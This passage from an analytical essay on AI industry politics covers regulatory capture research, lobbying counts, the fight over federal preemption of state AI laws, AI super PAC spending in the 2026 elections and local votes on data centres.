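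Another commenter, tlevin, made what is probably the strongest objection. Tabarrok's argument that governments will regulate AI badly by default does not show that advocating a particular rule is harmful. Showing that would require comparing failures like the environmental review law with successes such as the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. Tabarrok replied that even specific advocacy spreads a fear of AI that people can use to justify bad policies. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, is sceptical of AI regulation in general, but is puzzled that writers who want targeted rules against catastrophe keep opposing the actual bills, which a general suspicion of regulation always gives them a reason to do.

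### When influence amounts to capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

Lobbying alone does not establish regulatory capture. A company may lobby and lose. It may win a rule that is also good for the public, or tell an agency something true that the agency needs to know. A harmful policy may also have another cause, such as the Civil Aeronautics Board's fear of airline bankruptcies. To show capture, critics have to make a case for what the policy would have been without the industry's influence. People also first have to agree on what the public interest is, which is difficult for AI. In one set of interviews, experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

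Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they identified agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems policymakers discuss, as an important channel of influence. They identified direct advocacy in 13 interviews, and donations and gifts in only four. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, when no general-purpose AI regulation was yet in force in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops such models. The results are informed opinion from a small sample, and they are nearly three years old.

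Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed. They listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the totals depend heavily on which articles are included. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each one, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

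Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Many of the mechanisms they list, such as breaking copyright law or sponsoring a conference, can occur without changing any policy. The catalogue shows what to look for, but it doesn't support a claim that AI companies have captured their regulators.

US agencies generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them, and companies might use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets (agencies' public files on proposed rules or requests for information) and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

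Businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, universities 2.4 times as many, and trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, 1.7 times as many. This counts against the idea that companies dominate the comment process by volume of evidence. But a developer can give an agency valuable inside knowledge without citing anything, and Tran and colleagues had no data on how the comments affected regulators. Some earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so citing less may not weaken their influence much.

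### The race between regulators and a growing industry

Even if US policy was not captured in early 2024, it may be captured later. The political economist Steven Callander argues in *Regulating AI* (2025) that policymakers often can't tell what harm a technology does until people use it widely. By then the industry has grown and has more power to block new rules. Regulating before the industry is strong would solve this problem if everyone understood the technology, but nobody yet knows the best rules for AI.

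According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many voters rely on it, whether they live in politically important places, how much the public likes the industry, and how much money it has. Market size therefore does not translate directly into political power. Early entrants can also use their power against competitors by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later firms then have a reason to copy that approach, and better approaches may go unexplored.

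Callander suggests two kinds of remedy. One is to put an agency in charge of AI early, either a new one or an existing one that Congress names in advance, so that companies cannot seek out the friendliest regulator. A legislature has difficulty overruling an agency when doing so takes more than a simple majority. The other is to shape the industry so that no firm has every ingredient of political power. For example, a government could separate the businesses with the most money from those with many employees and a popular product.

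The early agency is the more promising idea. It partly answers Dickinson's objection that legislators don't know enough to write good AI rules, because Congress can decide who will make the rules before anyone knows what they should be. Callander accepts that the industry might capture the agency. Splitting up the industry seems less likely to work, since competitors can still lobby together and a government would need a good deal of political power to split it. Callander leaves out that the public learns too. As more people encounter AI at work or notice its effect on their electricity bills, opposition may grow along with the industry.

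### Catastrophic risk as a hard case

The sugar programme survives partly because each consumer loses so little. An AI catastrophe would also harm almost everyone, but each person's loss would be large.

If a set of AI rules lowered the chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity within ten years by one in a thousand, each American's chance of dying would fall by one in two thousand. In 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued one life saved at $11.8 million when judging safety measures, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. At that value, the rules would be worth $5,900 to each American, or $590 a year over the decade, compared with the $3 to $10 a year that the US sugar program costs each consumer. The one-in-a-thousand reduction is only an assumption. If the rules lowered the risk by one in a hundred thousand instead, they would be worth $5.90 a year to each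 American, which is about what the sugar program costs.

The larger stake does not remove free riding. Suppose a $100 million campaign would be certain to win the rules, and each dollar adds equally to its chance of success. A person who gives $100 raises that chance by one in a million and can expect about half a cent in return. The public is still a latent group, and a selfish voter still has no reason to study AI policy.

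But the stake matters to people who are even slightly unselfish. The same $100 brings Americans as a whole nearly $2 million in expected benefit, so a donor who values a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of a cent should give it. In an equally expensive campaign against the sugar programme, $100 would save sugar users at most $3,500 a year, and this donor would keep the money. This may partly explain why groups that campaign about AI catastrophe exist.

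The example also weakens Tabarrok's point about borders. Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, but rules worth nearly $2 trillion to them would justify a large expense even if their government ignored the benefits to foreigners. In Olson's terms, the United States could gain enough to pay for the rules by itself. Timing is probably a bigger obstacle than borders. Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster, and the diffuse public has often won only after a scandal or an accident. After a large enough catastrophe, it may be too late to pass the law.

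The people who run AI companies would also die in an AI catastrophe, so their interests are not simply opposed to the public's. But a company that slows down alone gives up profit, most of the added safety goes to other people, and a rival may go ahead anyway. Developers therefore face a free-rider problem, and some may want strict rules because the rules would bind everyone. From the outside this looks a lot like bootlegging, but one way to tell the difference is to check whether the company also supports exemptions for small rivals whose models pose little danger.

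## What AI lobbying and election spending have achieved

### How many lobbyists work on AI

AI companies have organised to lobby. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022.

The count of AI lobbyists comes from a search of disclosure forms for terms such as artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres, and it includes anyone whose forms mentioned one of these even once in the year. Someone who spent one afternoon on AI and the rest of the year on hospital payments therefore counts as much as a full-time AI lobbyist. The search also misses people, such as those who lobbied for data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form. The count doesn't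 measure how much time or money went into AI lobbying, or whether any of it changed a policy.

The lobbyists also don't all want the same thing. Many work for several clients, and Tanglis and O'Grady found 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and trade associations accounted for 82 percent of these, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest. Software firms made up less than a third of the corporate share. Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association each had about 30 lobbyists working on AI. Companies that mostly buy AI may want protection from the companies that sell it.

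Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen, which wants Congress to regulate AI, conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. But Congress had not regulated AI before the surge either, so the timing doesn't establish that lobbying was the cause. The number of AI lobbyists rose by two thirds in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release and as senators began holding hearings, so lobbyists may have come because regulation had become more likely.

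### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws, is a better test of what lobbying has achieved because companies have openly asked for it and Congress has voted on it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a single national framework as the industry's consistent demand. Companies argue that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

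In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the tally suggests, because a compromise had just failed and nobody gained by voting for a provision that was certain to lose. Even Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it.

The moratorium's opponents included Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties. State officials stood to lose power, and they already have staff, lawyers and access to their senators.

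Donald Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia later attacked AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won.

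Congress tried again in June 2026 with the draft that would freeze state laws for three years and require audits of the leading developers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote it, but Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. No preemption law had passed by the end of November. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

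In early 2025, a forecaster who compared only the AI companies with the general public would have predicted that preemption would pass, which so far it has not. Counting state governments among the losers could have led the forecaster to expect serious opposition, but adding them only after the vote to explain the result would be circular.

### What the super PACs spent

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, supporters of a national rulebook launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The network started with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,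 and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Investors like these may have enough at stake to pay even if the rest of the industry gives nothing, as in Olson's privileged group.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. In February, Anthropic announced $20 million for a related non-profit, which WYSU (2026) describes as opposing a federal freeze on state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". The company barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections.

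White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculated from federal filings up to 3 November that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. This total combines both networks and several smaller groups, so it is much more than the industry spent against regulation. It excludes state elections. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that more than $20 million in AI money had gone into those by August, mostly from Meta and Google.

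More than a quarter of the $79 million went into one contest, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, about $23 million in total. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million. White's figures imply roughly $27 million from all AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together. All three sources appeared months after the primary, so their totals probably differ because they include different committees.

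Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated an opponent but did not get a friendlier representative. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost. Leading the Future's $8.1 million may have been well spent if it made other legislators afraid to write AI laws. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) notes that AI spending is partly meant to send such a message.

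The networks put $50.7 million into primaries but were far more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows some of the closer contests, with figures from Stan and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Stan's figure for South Carolina is higher than White's, but it is a day newer and may include late filings.

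| Race | Main spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
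| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |

Every general-election loser in the table is a Republican, and Democrats did well across the country, so the national swing may explain these results better than anything to do with AI. The swing also makes Public First's success in Colorado less impressive, especially since the network backed a losing Republican in Alabama.

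### Did the money have any effect?

Election results alone don't show whether the spending had an effect. Graham lost, but might have lost by more without the money. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, but a group can get a high success rate by giving to candidates who would have won anyway.

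Success rates can mislead. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modelled themselves, advertised a rate of about 92 percent in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Totals for losses can also mislead. White calculated that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but $64 million of this was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio Senate race.

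To measure the effect on election results, a researcher would need to compare similar races with and without AI money. Ideally, a super PAC would choose at random which of several similar districts received its advertisements, but super PACs seem unlikely to agree to this. To measure the effect on policy, a researcher could compare how votes on preemption changed among legislators whom a network had supported or attacked and among similar legislators whom it had left alone. Bills that legislators abandoned out of fear would also count, but they are hard to find.

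AI election spending could have a large effect on policy even if it has little effect on general elections. In March, three Republicans backed by Leading the Future won primaries in Texas and North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that their seats were safe enough to all but guarantee three new allies in Congress. The network spent $500,000 on one of the candidates, Jessica Steinmann. A representative with a safe seat can vote on AI bills for decades, and most voters will never hear about those votes.

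Most of the advertisements did not discuss AI, according to researchers cited by the Arizona Capitol Times. The results of most of these elections are therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation.

### Why the industry met resistance

One possible reason for the industry's setbacks is that it split. When organised groups pay for both sides, client politics turns into interest-group politics. White told WYSU that the fight between the networks mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. The split predates the super PACs, since Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025. But one company's objection probably changed few of the 99 votes, and state officials had much more influence over senators. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that New York's primary was the only race both sides had fought over until then.

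The split also covers only some issues. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbies the White House, so they are on the same side about building data centres.

Another possibility is that public attention gave a diffuse interest political influence. Tanglis and O'Grady point to years of polls showing overwhelming public support for AI regulation. Such polls are weak evidence of political pressure, because people can tell a pollster they want regulation without caring much about it, and Congress had ignored the polls for years. People seem to have cared more in 2026. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk before the elections that AI was getting much more coverage in newspapers and other media. He thought that many politicians in both parties were waiting to see which way voters leaned before taking a position, and would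 feel obliged to act in 2027.

Sledge reports that campaign-finance experts saw the super PACs' retreat from contested races as a response to public hostility. The retreat is better evidence of that hostility's effect than a lost election, because Leading the Future had the money to compete. It mostly stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. But it may have expected its spending to have more influence in primaries, where fewer people vote. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

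Data centres are different because much of their cost is local. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and only one result favoured the data centres, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The measures differed in what they proposed (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of them. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres altogether. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were only advisory. One Wisconsin community will now hold a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million, and voters in Nevada refused to allow data centres in part of the Eldorado Valley. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where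 voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

These votes fit the heuristic quite well. People near a data centre worry about noise, water and the strain on the local grid, and there are few enough of them to organise. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. Ballot measures are direct votes, and Stigler expected the oil quotas to fail in a vote of that kind.

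The towns behind the 40-out-of-41 figure are not a fair sample of American opinion, because a town is more likely to hold a vote where a project has already made people angry. But opposition in Ohio extended beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

Anger over data centres also reached the larger races. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat, called his opponent "the face of data centers", and Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". Local costs gave candidates an easy way to attack an industry whose other policies few voters follow. The effects of public attention and of data centres are hard to separate, because data centres caused much of the attention. But data centres can't explain the Senate's vote in 2025, for which resistance from state governments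 is a more plausible cause.

### What the industry still gets

Congress has still not passed a general law that sets safety requirements for AI developers. This is a success for companies that want weak rules, and it requires no vote. But it is hard to say how much lobbying contributed, because Congress has difficulty passing most bills. The same difficulty has protected state laws from preemption, so companies that wanted both weak federal rules and no state rules have got only the first.

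Tax breaks look more like the sugar programme. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state almost $3.3 billion, or about $100 per Texan. James Talarico called for an end to the exemption and won a seat in the US Senate, but the Senate has no say over Texas sales tax.

Companies can also pursue their interests in places that voters rarely watch. Tanglis and O'Grady report that a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission runs a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition at PJM, which operates the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states. PJM's discussions can affect household electricity bills, but almost no households take part in them, and the industry can win there even after losing 40 local votes.

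The European Union is a useful comparison because it already has a binding law, the AI Act. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The delay is 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products like medical devices. The companies got a good part of what they asked for.

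The delay is not clear evidence of regulatory capture, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and the EU might have postponed the duties even without the lobbying. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people. Voters can easily understand that ban, whereas most have probably never heard of the delay.
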